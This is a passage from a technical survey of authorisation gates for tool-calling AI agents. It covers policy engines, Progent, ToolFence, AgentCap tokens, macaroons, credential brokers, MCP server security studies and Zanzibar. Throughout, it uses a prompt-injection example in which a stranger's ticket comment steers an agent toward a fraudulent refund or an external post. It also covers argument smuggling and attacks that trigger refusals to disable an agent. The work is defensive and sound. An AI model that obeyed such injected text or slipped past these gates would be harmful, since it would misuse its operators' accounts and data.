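The gate should refuse any tool without a reviewed entry. Default refusal does this as long as the rules name each action individually. A rule that permits "every tool on the chat server" also permits a tool the supplier adds next month, before anyone at the company has seen it.

Changes to a tool that the company has already approved are easier to miss. Suppose the chat supplier gives `post_message` a new optional argument, `also_send_to`, that copies the message to a second channel. An agent could then make a call with the billing team's channel in `channel`, which the policy checks, and the partners' channel in `also_send_to`. ScopeGate would allow this call because it checks only the arguments that its policy constrains. ToolFence would refuse it because it requires a permission to cover every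 argument in the call.

The company can catch such changes by storing a fingerprint of the name, description and argument schema in each definition it reviews. When the definition a server lists for a tool no longer matches its fingerprint, the gate treats the tool as new and refuses it until someone has reviewed it again. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends reviewing tool permissions every quarter, which helps remove unused permissions but could leave `also_send_to` open for three months. If the supplier changes what the server does but not the tool's definition, the fingerprint still matches, so the company also needs control over which version of the server it runs, or a reason to trust the supplier.

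### Roles and attributes

Role-based rules attach permissions to a job. The company defines a "billing maintainer" role, lists what it may do, and assigns the maintenance agent to it. Attribute-based rules test properties of the request, such as the agent's role, the arguments, the resource or the time.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribute-based access control system for agents. A small client, which takes about ten lines of code to install, intercepts each tool call and sends the details to a central server. The server can apply written rules or refer the decision to a language model or a person, and the client then enforces the decision. The rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's properties, the arguments, the address a call is sent to and the history of the session. The paper describes the design and what its rules can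 express, but reports no measurements of how well they work.

The difference matters once several teams share the agent. If the company has twelve teams, an administrator using only roles needs twelve of them to keep each team's notes in its own channel, and a thirteenth when a new team forms. One attribute-based rule can replace all of these roles by permitting a post if the channel belongs to the user's team and no outsiders can read it.

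Roles are easier to audit, however. To find out who can deploy the billing system, an administrator reads the list of people and agents with the right role. Under attribute-based rules, the answer depends on values that may differ from one call to the next. Those values also have to be correct. In AgentGuard, the agent's side supplies the identity, role and trust level, so the company must make sure that trusted code fills them in and that the model can't. A sensible policy for the maintenance agent would use a role to limit which tools it can use and attributes to limit what it can do with them. In an example from AWS, anyone with the clinician role may reschedule appointments, but only for their own patients.

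### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The AWS gateway described earlier is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore's policy engine, which decides on each call, became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The customer's security staff can change the policy without editing the agent's code. Before enforcing a policy, the customer can run it on live traffic in a mode that only logs the decisions it would have made.

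AgentCore generates its vocabulary from the tools connected to the gateway. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each MCP tool becomes an action, and its arguments become typed input values that a rule can test. This saves work and lets AgentCore reject a rule that mentions a nonexistent tool or argument. But the vocabulary covers only names and types, so it records that `amount` is a whole number and not that the tool moves money.

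The resource in an AgentCore rule is always the gateway, and customers can't define their own resource types. Rule 4 of the example policy, which forbids posts to any external channel, therefore has no direct equivalent. The channel appears only as an input value of `post_message`, and if the ticket tracker can also publish text, the company has to write a second rule with that tool's argument name. The policy engine also receives the value as the agent wrote it, so anyone who wants to resolve aliases has to do it before the call reaches the engine.

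Customers also have to decide whether the caller field stands for the person or the agent, because a rule written for one will give the wrong result for the other. For users who sign in through an identity provider, the field contains an identifier and details such as a username or role. One of AWS's sample refund rules requires the username "John", while another, nearly identical rule requires "refund-agent".

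Size caps limit how many tools one policy can cover. AWS caps a single policy at 10 KB, and the combined vocabulary of all tools on all gateways attached to an engine must stay under 400 KB. The maintenance agent's five components should fit easily, but a large company may have to divide its tools among several engines and keep the engines' policies consistent by hand.

Plain Cedar evaluates each call separately, as InfoQ (2026) points out, so it can't express a rule such as "no outside messages after reading confidential data". AWS now has customers write policies in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar in which existing Cedar rules remain valid. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that Dogwood rules can also check earlier calls in the session and scores from guardrails, such as an estimate of whether a text contains a prompt attack.

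### Who may write the policy

AgentCore can also use a model to write a policy from a plain-language description. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this, because he requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. The ban covers rules drafted in advance and lists loaded at the start of a session. He also requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation.

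He argues that anything else would be circular. If a model also writes the list of permitted accounts, the injected text that changes a proposed call might also change the list, and the gate would then approve the attacker's account.

A drawback of his rule is that one fixed policy has to suit every task. Most tickets don't call for a refund, but some do, so the policy must always allow refunds, even when the agent is only correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation. An attacker can use anything the policy allows. Manual policies are also error-prone, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in Mellafe Zuvic's main test, but the policy there had only one permitted account to list.

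Designers who have a model write the policy reply that this is circular only if the model reads the attacker's text before it writes the rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. The rules name tools and set conditions on their arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them.

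As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes to the policy, and by then it may have read hostile text. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, whether the new policy *P*′ allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If so, the change takes effect automatically. If the new policy allows even one additional call, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In tests, 6% of the proposed changes were expansions. Should the stranger's comment persuade the model to permit posts in the partners' channel, the solver will flag the change, and the result depends on who or what approves expansions.

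The solver guarantees only that the set of permitted calls doesn't grow without approval, not that the right calls remain. Suppose the first policy allows a refund to any account, because Ines's request didn't specify one. The stranger's comment then leads the model to restrict refunds to the stranger's account. Because this change narrows the policy, Progent would apply it automatically, and the only refund still permitted would be the fraudulent one.

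ToolFence restricts where the values of sensitive arguments may come from. A model given only the user's request and the reviewed manifest writes a set of permissions, each with a limit on how often the agent may use it. For every sensitive argument, the permission either fixes an exact value from the request or a trusted record, or names the tool and field that must supply the value. For example, a refund permission could require the account number to come from the customer's billing record, so the gate would reject a number from a ticket comment. If the agent needs a permission missing from this set, a second, isolated model reviews the request and may add the permission. The agent must then propose the call again, and the gate checks it as usual.

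In one test under attack, removing this second step cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as before. The first set of permissions evidently left out steps that the tasks needed. A model wrote those permissions, though, so the test doesn't show that a policy written by people would have done as badly.

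*ScopeJudge* (2026) further supports rules that depend on the task. When language models judged the calls of security-testing agents against a general policy alone, the median judge caught 0.5% of the calls that went beyond the task. When the judges also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%. Fixed rules over arguments may behave differently from models acting as judges, but a general policy can't contain a limit that appears only in the user's request.

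The user's request can also be misleading. In one experiment, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Li, Cao and Xiao also found that an attacker could spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model might then grant too much access. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of long attacks of this kind still succeeded, depending on the agent's model. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a stricter position, in which a model may shape the first policy but only ordinary code can change it once untrusted text has arrived. It concedes that enforcement can't correct a permission that the policy granted on purpose.

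Ticket 412 shows a more basic weakness. Ines asked the agent only to deal with the ticket, without mentioning a repository, refund or account. A model that sees only her request has to guess these details, but if it reads the ticket to find them, it also reads the stranger's comment. And if Ines asked for a deployment that only a release manager may approve, a policy derived faithfully from her words would permit it.

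Mellafe Zuvic's argument therefore applies best to the company's outer limits, and model-written rules are easiest to justify within those limits. Progent allows this division because an organisation can write fixed policies that take priority over the task's own, and the model cannot permit a call that they forbid. The company could fix the ban on external posts, the need for a release manager's approval and the rule that refunds go only to the account on record, and let a model decide which of the remaining permissions each ticket requires. This would still break Mellafe Zuvic's rule as he states it, but even if the stranger's comment completely fooled the model, any refund would go to the customer who had opened the ticket.

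## Whose authority a call carries

In the company's policy, the caller is always the maintenance agent, and the person it works for appears only in the context. The agent's authority, *A*, is the set of actions that its grants allow, whoever is using it. The user's authority, *U*, is the set of actions that the company lets that person take without an agent. The intersection, *A* ∩ *U*, is the set of actions that both may take.

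### A trainee with a senior agent

Suppose Tom, a trainee in customer support, asks the maintenance agent to handle ticket 412. The agent's service account can read the billing code and deploy the billing system, because the agent usually works for senior engineers. Tom can do neither. But he can post in the partners' channel, because answering partners is part of his job, and the company never lets the agent post there.

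| Action | Agent may | Tom may | Both may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 412 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a documentation change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the billing code | Yes | No | No |
| Deploy the billing system, with approval | Yes | No | No |
| Post in the partners' channel | No | Yes | No |

If the gate checks only the agent's authority, Tom can read the billing code by asking the agent for it, which makes the agent a confused deputy even though nobody has attacked it. If the gate checks only Tom's authority, a stranger's comment could get the agent to post in a channel that the company reserves for people. The gate prevents both problems by checking the intersection, which allows a call only if Tom and the agent are each authorized to make it.

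Rule 1 of the Cedar policy approximates the intersection by naming the agent and requiring the user to belong to the billing team. But team membership may not match the user's actual permissions. If the repository's administrator suspends Ines's access but leaves her on the team, the rule still lets her read the code through the agent. To prevent this, the gate can look up Ines's permissions in the repository, or make the call with her credential so that the repository checks her permissions itself.

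The intersection doesn't suit every task. A nightly job has no user, so it needs its own grants. The company may also want to let Tom obtain small refunds through the agent without giving him access to the payment system. This requires an explicit grant for that combination of user and agent. The intersection also doesn't stop prompt injection. When Ines uses the agent, she and the agent are both allowed to read billing code, so hostile text can still make the agent read it.

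Sub-agents add more parties. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "composite principal", a description of the caller that records the whole chain of delegation. A policy can then check who delegated to whom and within what limits.

### Looking up a grant or carrying a token

A gate can look up the caller's grants at each call, or the caller can present a signed token that the gate verifies. Like a stored result, a token can outlast the permission behind it. If Ines leaves the billing team at noon, a token issued at 11:59 and valid for an hour works until 12:59, unless the gate also checks a list of revoked tokens. Looking up current grants avoids this, but it needs a working connection to the grant store. If the gate fails closed, it blocks the agent's calls during an outage.

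*CAPMAS* (2026) distinguishes identity tokens, which show who holds them, from capability tokens, which specify what the holder may do. An agent that gives its identity token to a sub-agent also gives it access to everything the token covers. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service, lets the holder exchange a token for a narrower one. But according to *AIP* (2026), the holder has to go back to the authorisation server that issues tokens to do this.

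### How AgentCap issues and checks a token

AgentCap, the gate by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao in which a policy engine issues permissions and a gateway checks them, combines tokens with lookups. Each permission is a token with thirteen fields. For the €18.40 refund on ticket 412, they might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | `t-51` |
| Agent | Maintenance agent |
| Session | `s-88` |
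| Action | Write |
| Resource | Billing refunds |
| Declared intent | Correct an overcharge |
| Trust score when issued | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Read the invoice |
| Exclusion groups | Financial writes |
| Audit record | `a-731` |

The 30-second lifetime and the budget of one call come from the paper's sample rule for bank transfers. The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

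1. The agent isn't sandboxed, meaning that AgentCap hasn't cut it off after earlier misbehaviour.
2. The catalogue contains the capability that the agent requests.
3. Protected arguments have an acceptable source. The refund fails here if the account number appears only in a stranger's comment, but passes if the customer's billing record also contains it and the policy marks that record as trusted.
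4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score meets the capability's threshold.
6. The agent holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session. The refund therefore has to follow before the token for reading the invoice expires.
7. The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions in that session.

The model supplies the declared intent, so a hijacked model can supply a permitted one. The intent field only ties the token to one stated purpose, so that the agent can't reuse the token for another.

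When the agent presents the token, the gateway verifies the policy engine's signature without contacting the engine. It then checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, how much of the budget remains, and whether the agent, action and resource match the call. The budget and revocation checks need up-to-date records, so AgentCap still depends on shared state.

None of the thirteen fields identifies the user. If Tom and Ines start sessions under the same policy, AgentCap gives the agent the same permissions in both. To give them different permissions, the company would have to add the user to the policy or load a different policy for each person. The fields also omit the call's arguments. AgentCap relies on its wrapper, the trusted software through which the agent calls tools, to send the same account number that the policy engine checked. Adding a fingerprint of the arguments to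 the token would let the gateway confirm that the two match.

### Trust scores

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. A normal outcome raises it to *t* + *r*(1 − *t*), and an anomalous outcome, which includes any refusal by the gate, lowers it to *t*(1 − *d*). With the default values of *r* = 0.01, *d* = 0.3 and a starting score of 0.8, three anomalies in a row lower the score as follows:

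0.8 → 0.560 → 0.392 → 0.274

The agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly, and AgentCap sandboxes it after the third. Recovery is much slower. The sample rule for bank transfers requires a score of at least 0.8, so one anomaly blocks them. By the formula, the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can make transfers again.

This limits how long a hijacked agent can probe for gaps in the policy, but it also lets attackers disable the agent. A ticket comment that provokes three refused calls could shut it down for everyone. In the 23 configurations Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested, AgentCap sandboxed the agent after one to ten anomalies. AgentCap always authorised the legitimate request included in each trial, but the trials didn't test whether a busy agent can keep working while a stranger provokes refusals.

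### A two-step delegation

An agent that holds an AgentCap token can delegate part of its authority to another agent in the same session. The policy must allow delegation between those two types of agent and sets a maximum depth. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining depth *d*, the child token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

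(Here *r* and *d* stand for the resource and the depth, not for the rates in the trust formula.) Passing on authority that can be narrowed but never widened is called attenuation. Suppose the maintenance agent asks a search agent to find the rounding code, and the search agent asks a test agent to read one of the tests:

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
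| Maintenance agent | Read, billing repository | 10 | 10:02:00 | 2 |
| Search agent | Read, billing repository | 4 | 10:01:00 | 1 |
| Test agent | Read, billing repository | 1 | 10:00:40 | 0 |

Each agent signs the token it delegates. When the test agent makes its call, the gateway traces its token back to the maintenance agent's, checking each token's signature and limits and whether it has been revoked. It then verifies that the policy engine signed the original token. If the company revokes the search agent's token at 10:00:30, the test agent's token also stops working, even though it had ten seconds left.

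The search agent couldn't have given the test agent five calls, an expiry of 10:01:30 or permission to write. The test agent can't delegate, because the next depth would have to be below zero. Because the resource has to stay the same, the search agent also can't set some useful restrictions, such as limiting the test agent to a single file. The condition *b*′ ≤ *b* compares each child only with its parent, so on its own it would let the maintenance agent give ten calls to each of five sub-agents. To keep the total at ten, the gateway also has to deduct every child's calls from the parent's budget.

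### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced macaroons as a more flexible alternative to the cookies and keys that websites use. They made attenuated tokens practical for web services. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

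Suppose the repository service has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with a random identifier *n*. Adding two caveats produces this chain:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "repository = billing")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read")

The final macaroon contains the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. Its holder can use *s*₂ as the key for a third caveat, such as one that restricts access to a single file. The holder would need *s*₁ to remove "operation = read", and can't derive it from *s*₂. The service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with the code in the macaroon, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

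A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The company could issue a deployment macaroon that works only with a current approval from the release managers' system.

The main weakness of macaroons is that verifying one requires the root key, which, as *AIP* points out, also lets its holder forge one. AgentCap uses public-key signatures, so its gateway can verify a token but not create one. Macaroons are still more flexible for delegation, because they can narrow the action and the resource. In *CAPMAS*, a manager agent adds a read-only caveat before passing a macaroon to the agent that queries a database.

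Short lifetimes reduce the damage from a stolen or outdated token, and issuing macaroons takes so little computation that each one can last only a few seconds. Birgisson and colleagues list three other ways to handle revocation: requiring recent proof that the permission still holds, checking outside records such as revocation lists, and splitting a credential into parts that the holder must collect again.

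### Keeping the real credentials in the gate

The tokens that a gate issues are separate from the credentials that services accept, such as the password for the billing repository. To stop the agent from bypassing the gate with that password in a shell command, the company can store the password in the gate, which then acts as a credential broker:

1. The agent sends its call to the gate without the repository password.
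2. The gate identifies the agent, user and session, and checks the call against the policy.
3. If the policy allows the call, the gate attaches the password and forwards the call to the repository.
4. The gate returns the result to the agent and keeps the password.

A shell command that contacts the repository directly now fails because it has no password. The model can't leak the password either, since it never receives it. This protection works only if the service requires a credential and the agent can't reach another copy of that credential, such as an old one in a configuration file.

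AgentCap doesn't provide this protection by default. Its gateway accepts the AgentCap token, but the tool server may hold a separate credential for the underlying service. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that attackers can't bypass the gateway, so the company has to block other routes to the tool server.

Because the gate holds every credential, an attacker who takes it over can use all five of the company's components. A gate that misidentifies callers is dangerous even if nobody breaks into it, because the services behind it may receive every request under the gate's account, with nothing to distinguish Tom's requests from Ines's.

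Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a related confused deputy attack on proxies that connect to outside services. If a proxy uses the same client identity for all its users and the outside service records a user's earlier consent in a browser cookie, a malicious client may be able to obtain an authorisation code without the user being asked again.

The company can limit the damage by giving the gate separate, short-lived credentials for each component, with no more access than the component needs. Where a service supports it, the credential should also be tied to the user. The repository can then refuse Tom's request for billing code even if the gate mistakenly allows it.

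### How 6,137 servers handle authorisation

Many tool servers already hold credentials in this way but don't check who is calling. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026), Huang, Dai and colleagues analysed the public source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python and JavaScript and classified 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure.

Their software finds where each tool call starts to run and traces the code from there to sensitive operations, such as executing a command or sending a network request. It then looks for an authorisation check along the way. If a check's effect is unclear, the software runs the server and tests whether calls succeed without fresh authorisation.

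Huang and colleagues divide the insecure cases into three types. Some tools have no authorisation check. Others check once, store the result and reuse it for later calls. The third type checks at runtime, but relies on stored state or on partial checks that don't apply consistently. A server can have more than one type.

In the second type, one caller's authorisation also covers other callers. Suppose an administrator starts the company's chat server with a powerful access token, and an unknown agent that can reach the server later asks it to post a message. The server still has the token and doesn't check who is asking, so it posts the message. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in servers for the workplace chat service Slack and for AWS cost data. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, and the request looks legitimate to the service.

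The study measured published code, so its 46.4% figure isn't the share of MCP servers in use that attackers can exploit. GitHub stars are a rough sign of popularity, and about 85% of the projects had 50 or fewer, so many may have few users. The study's threat model also assumes that an attacker can send calls to the server. A server without an authorisation check is much less exposed if it runs on one person's computer and no other program can reach it.

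More popular projects weren't clearly safer. About 65% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 stars were insecure, although that group had only about 66 servers. A separate preliminary analysis of 87 popular MCP-related projects found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The rates differ partly because the first analysis counted insecure patterns in code, which are easier to find than flaws that give an attacker control of a server.

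The percentage is also uncertain. The study's breakdown by popularity adds up to about 5,400 classified servers, not 6,137. Using the smaller total would make the insecure share 52.7%. In a test on 100 randomly chosen projects, the software missed 7.7% of authorisation cases in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript. Missing a real authorisation check would make a server look less secure than it is.

### Authentication on live servers

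A measurement from May looked at servers that were running on the public internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find candidates, then sent each one an MCP connection request. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
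|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The search engines can miss servers behind firewalls, so the shares may not hold for private company networks like the maintenance agent's.

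Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client program with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send a user a link to the server's genuine login page. Once the user agreed, the server would send the authorisation code to the attacker, who could exchange it for access to the user's account.

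The 119 servers were chosen because they let clients register automatically, so they could be tested without arranging access by hand. Another 316 servers were excluded because they were behind strict company access controls. The result shows that this kind of registration is often unsafe, but the sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate the flaw rate for all 2,428 OAuth servers.

The two studies cover different checks, so their percentages can't be added or compared directly. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a server establishes who is connecting, and Huang and colleagues examined whether it authorises that caller for each operation. A server could identify every user correctly and still let all of them deploy the billing system.

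### What MCP requires and leaves open

MCP's rules address some of these failures. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision, authorisation remains optional. Servers that offer it over HTTP should use OAuth, and the following rules then apply:

- The client must send an access token with every request.
- When it requests a token, the client must name the server it intends to use.
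- The server must verify that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

Under the last rule, a gateway that acts as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can't forward the maintenance agent's token to the billing server. It has to obtain a separate token that names the billing server as the intended recipient. This stops a token for the documentation server from opening the billing repository, provided the authorisation server supports MCP's method of naming recipients.

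Servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from the environment instead. A shell on that machine may be able to read those credentials too, so the company should prefer remote servers for anything sensitive or run the shell in a separate environment.

The July revision also discourages the automatic registration behind the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should now identify themselves through a document at a web address they control, although the older method remains available for compatibility. Huang and colleagues had recommended tying authorisation to a session created when a client first connects. The revision removed sessions from the protocol, so servers that follow it have to tie authorisation to the caller's identity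 on each request instead.

MCP distinguishes clients that act for a user from those that act on their own behalf, but it doesn't specify how to combine a user's authority with an agent's, so a server doesn't have to work out which permissions Tom and the maintenance agent share. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed to an open request for explicit support for exchanging tokens on a user's behalf, and described companies as improvising this step. The July list of changes doesn't include that support. According to Anthropic, administrators can grant access to Claude's connectors through existing user groups. This determines who may use a connector, but not which calls the agent may make for them.

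MCP expresses permissions as scopes, which are names such as `files:read`. A server may require different scopes depending on a call's arguments, but MCP doesn't require this. MCP also has no standard rules for where arguments come from or which permissions an agent may not combine. When a token lacks a scope, the server can refuse the call and name the scope it needs. The client should then request that scope along with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through a task.

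The Agentic AI Foundation says this is useful for long-running work, where an agent may need more privileges as it learns more. A token's authority therefore tends to grow during a task, whereas an AgentCap delegation can only shrink. If the maintenance agent starts by reading billing code for Ines and later gets a deployment scope, its new token covers both. The gate still has to check each deployment separately, including whether a release manager has approved that version.

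## Central and distributed checks

The company can check the maintenance agent's calls at one gateway in front of all five components, inside each component, or in both places. A gate involves four jobs: writing the policy, deciding on each call, enforcing the decision and logging it. The company can centralise some of these jobs and leave others local, and four common designs divide them differently:

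| Design | Writing the policy | Deciding | Enforcing | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Checks in each tool service | Local | Local | Local | Local |
| Middleware in each agent | Either | Either | Local, in the harness | Local, unless agents forward their logs |
| Central policy with local enforcement | Central | Either | Local, in the tool service | Local, unless services forward their logs |

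Middleware is code in the harness that intercepts each call before it leaves the agent. It can check the call locally or query a central server. Microsoft describes an endpoint that every agent calls before it runs a tool, and that returns a ruling such as allow, deny or require approval. This centralizes the decisions, but each team's harness still has to make the request and enforce the ruling, so a team that forgets to install the middleware has no gate.

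In the fourth design, a tool service can either send each call to a central decision point or check it against a local copy of the central policy. The two versions make the same decisions except when the policy has just changed or the network fails.

### Consistency, records and revocation

A central gate can provide consistent decisions, a single audit record and quick revocation. Consistency is the most obvious benefit. After Ines left the billing team, the components made conflicting decisions about what the agent could do for her. A gateway with one policy and one membership list would have refused her requests for both billing code and deployments.

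But this is a reason to write the policy centrally, and the company could get most of the benefit by sending the same policy to five local decision points. The copies might differ for a few minutes after a change, so each decision should record which version of the policy it used. A mistake in a gateway also affects every component behind it. If the gateway's membership list still includes Ines, she can access all five.

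A fault in a shared component can spread widely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites a flaw at Asana, a maker of work management software. The flaw mixed data between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 organisations. It was in how the service separated its customers, not in a gate, but a gate shared by many teams could fail just as widely.

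A single audit record is useful because investigators often can't answer simple questions from the components' own logs. To find out what the agent did for Ines on Tuesday, they would have to combine five logs in different formats, some of which identify only the agent's service account. A gateway can record every call, including refused ones, in one format with the user's name.

However, the gateway can record only what it forwarded. If the deployment tool accepts a call and then fails halfway, the gateway's log shows a permitted deployment, and only the tool's log shows that the old version is still running. The company therefore needs both logs and a way to match their entries. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, the policy engine creates the audit record together with the decision and puts the record's identifier in the token before signing it. If a service logs the identifier,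 its entry can be matched to the decision.

CoSAI similarly recommends recording tool calls and their arguments in the host, the client and the server, and using a gateway to centralise logging. A log that contains every argument will also contain any secrets the agent tried to send, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

Revocation takes effect quickly only if the gateway looks up the caller's grants on every call, because stored results and unexpired tokens can remain in use after the permission is revoked. Even then, revocation can't undo a message the agent has already posted.

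### Google's Zanzibar

A central system can make access decisions on a much larger scale than the company would need. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. The system held more than two trillion permission records and answered more than 10 million queries per second on over 10,000 servers.

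Services at Google query Zanzibar to check whether a user has a certain relation to an object, such as whether Ines is a "viewer" of a document. Relations can refer to groups and to each other, so a rule can make every editor a viewer too. Zanzibar makes the decisions centrally, but each service defines its own rules in Zanzibar's language and enforces them.

Even the decisions are only logically central. Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in more than 30 locations and answers most queries from a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the company used such a system and removed Ines's access to the billing repository at noon, and a colleague added a file of payment keys at 12:01. If the system then checked the agent's next request against a copy that still had the 11:59 permissions, Ines would receive a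 file added after she lost access.

Zanzibar prevents this with a timestamp token called a zookie:

1. When the colleague saves the file, the repository asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may change it. Zanzibar uses the latest permissions and returns a zookie with the current time.
2. The repository stores the zookie with the file.
3. When the agent requests the file for Ines, the repository sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which has to use permissions at least as recent as 12:01.

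Ines lost her access before then, so Zanzibar denies her request. A file last changed at 11:00 has an older zookie, so a nearby copy of the permissions could still briefly let her read it. Google accepts this short delay for old content because it makes checks faster, but it checks every change to content against the latest permissions. An agent gate could similarly allow slightly old permissions for reads and require current ones for posts, refunds and deployments.

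The servers also receive changes to the rules at different times. For each request, Zanzibar picks a version of the rules that every server in the cluster can use, so that all servers working on the request apply the same rules. The company would need something similar if it sent its policy to five local decision points and one call required answers from more than one.

Zanzibar shows that central decisions can work for many unrelated services, given enough engineering. However, it checks only a user's relation to an object, and an agent gate has to check more than that. Zanzibar could establish that Ines may use the refund tool, but the relation doesn't include the amount of the refund or the source of the account number. A gate could use a system like Zanzibar to look up grants, but it would still have to check the call's arguments itself.

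### What each service knows

The best reason to put checks in the tool services is that each service holds the current state of its own resources. The chat service's records show whether outsiders can read a channel at the moment a message arrives, and the deployment tool's records show whether someone withdrew version 7.3 a minute ago. A gateway has to query the service or keep a copy of this state, and the state can change between the gateway's check and the action. The service can prevent this by checking the state and performing the action as one operation.

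However, each service has little information beyond its own records. Deciding whether the maintenance agent may issue a refund requires the ticket tracker's record of which customer opened ticket 412, the billing system's record of that customer's account, and the staff directory's record of whether Ines may request refunds. The billing system could request the other two records, but if all five services do this for all their rules, the company will have built the same central lookup five times.

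The argument also depends on the services checking permissions at all. CoSAI says every endpoint service should have its own access control, but Huang and colleagues classified nearly half of the MCP servers they studied as insecure. When a company can't change a supplier's server, a gateway may be the only place to add a missing check.

Local checks have another advantage when no single company controls all the agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that signed tokens are easier to scale in open systems with short-lived agents, because a service can verify a token and its limits on its own. If the maintenance agent worked with agents from other companies, the companies would be unlikely to agree on one gateway. This matters much less for an agent whose five components all serve the same company. Signed tokens still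 rely on central trust in whoever signs them, so someone who stole the signing key could make tokens that every service accepts.

The remaining argument for local checks is that they have no single point of failure. That depends on what the checks need to run, as the downtime example below shows.

### A central runtime against a gateway-and-service split

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a gate's placement does not affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through it, but Surapani and colleagues say that moving the enforcement point can change what happens to a call. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests a related question by building the same set of checks in two architectures.

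The first, HCP, is a central runtime. It keeps the grants, the protected data, the tasks and the audit log in one program. It can also give an agent a handle, which is a reference to a piece of data, instead of the data itself. The second architecture divides the checks between a gateway and the tool service. Both are meant to satisfy eight rules, which Liu calls invariants. The table applies them to the maintenance agent and shows where the second design checks them:

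| Invariant | Example | Checked in |
|---|---|---|
| A description can't grant permission | A tool description that claims anyone may deploy has no effect | Gateway |
| An approval counts only if a grant already exists | Ines can't approve a post that the agent has no grant to make | Gateway |
| The check applies to the resource the tool will actually use | An old channel name that now leads to the partners' channel counts as the partners' channel | Service |
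| A permission belongs to a particular caller | Tom can't use a grant issued for Ines, unless he has a grant of his own | Service |
| A call must match an active grant for that operation and resource | An expired or revoked permission to read billing code fails | Service |
| An explicit transfer must satisfy the rules of the source and the destination | The system won't pass a customer's personal data to a destination that doesn't accept it | Service |
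| Every refusal produces a record of that attempt | A log entry from an earlier call can't explain today's refusal | Service |
| Protocol messages and approvals must be valid for the current request, and an approval works once | The approval for version 7.3 can't deploy version 7.4, or deploy 7.3 twice | Gateway |

Liu then ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows on five configurations. The weakest only connects the agent to its tools. The second adds protections that an operator might put around a connection, including an ownership check, a scanner for suspicious content and approval prompts. Its operator approves every prompt. The third has the same protections, but its operator declines every high-risk prompt. The last two are HCP and the gateway-and-service design.

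| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks prevented | Inconclusive | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
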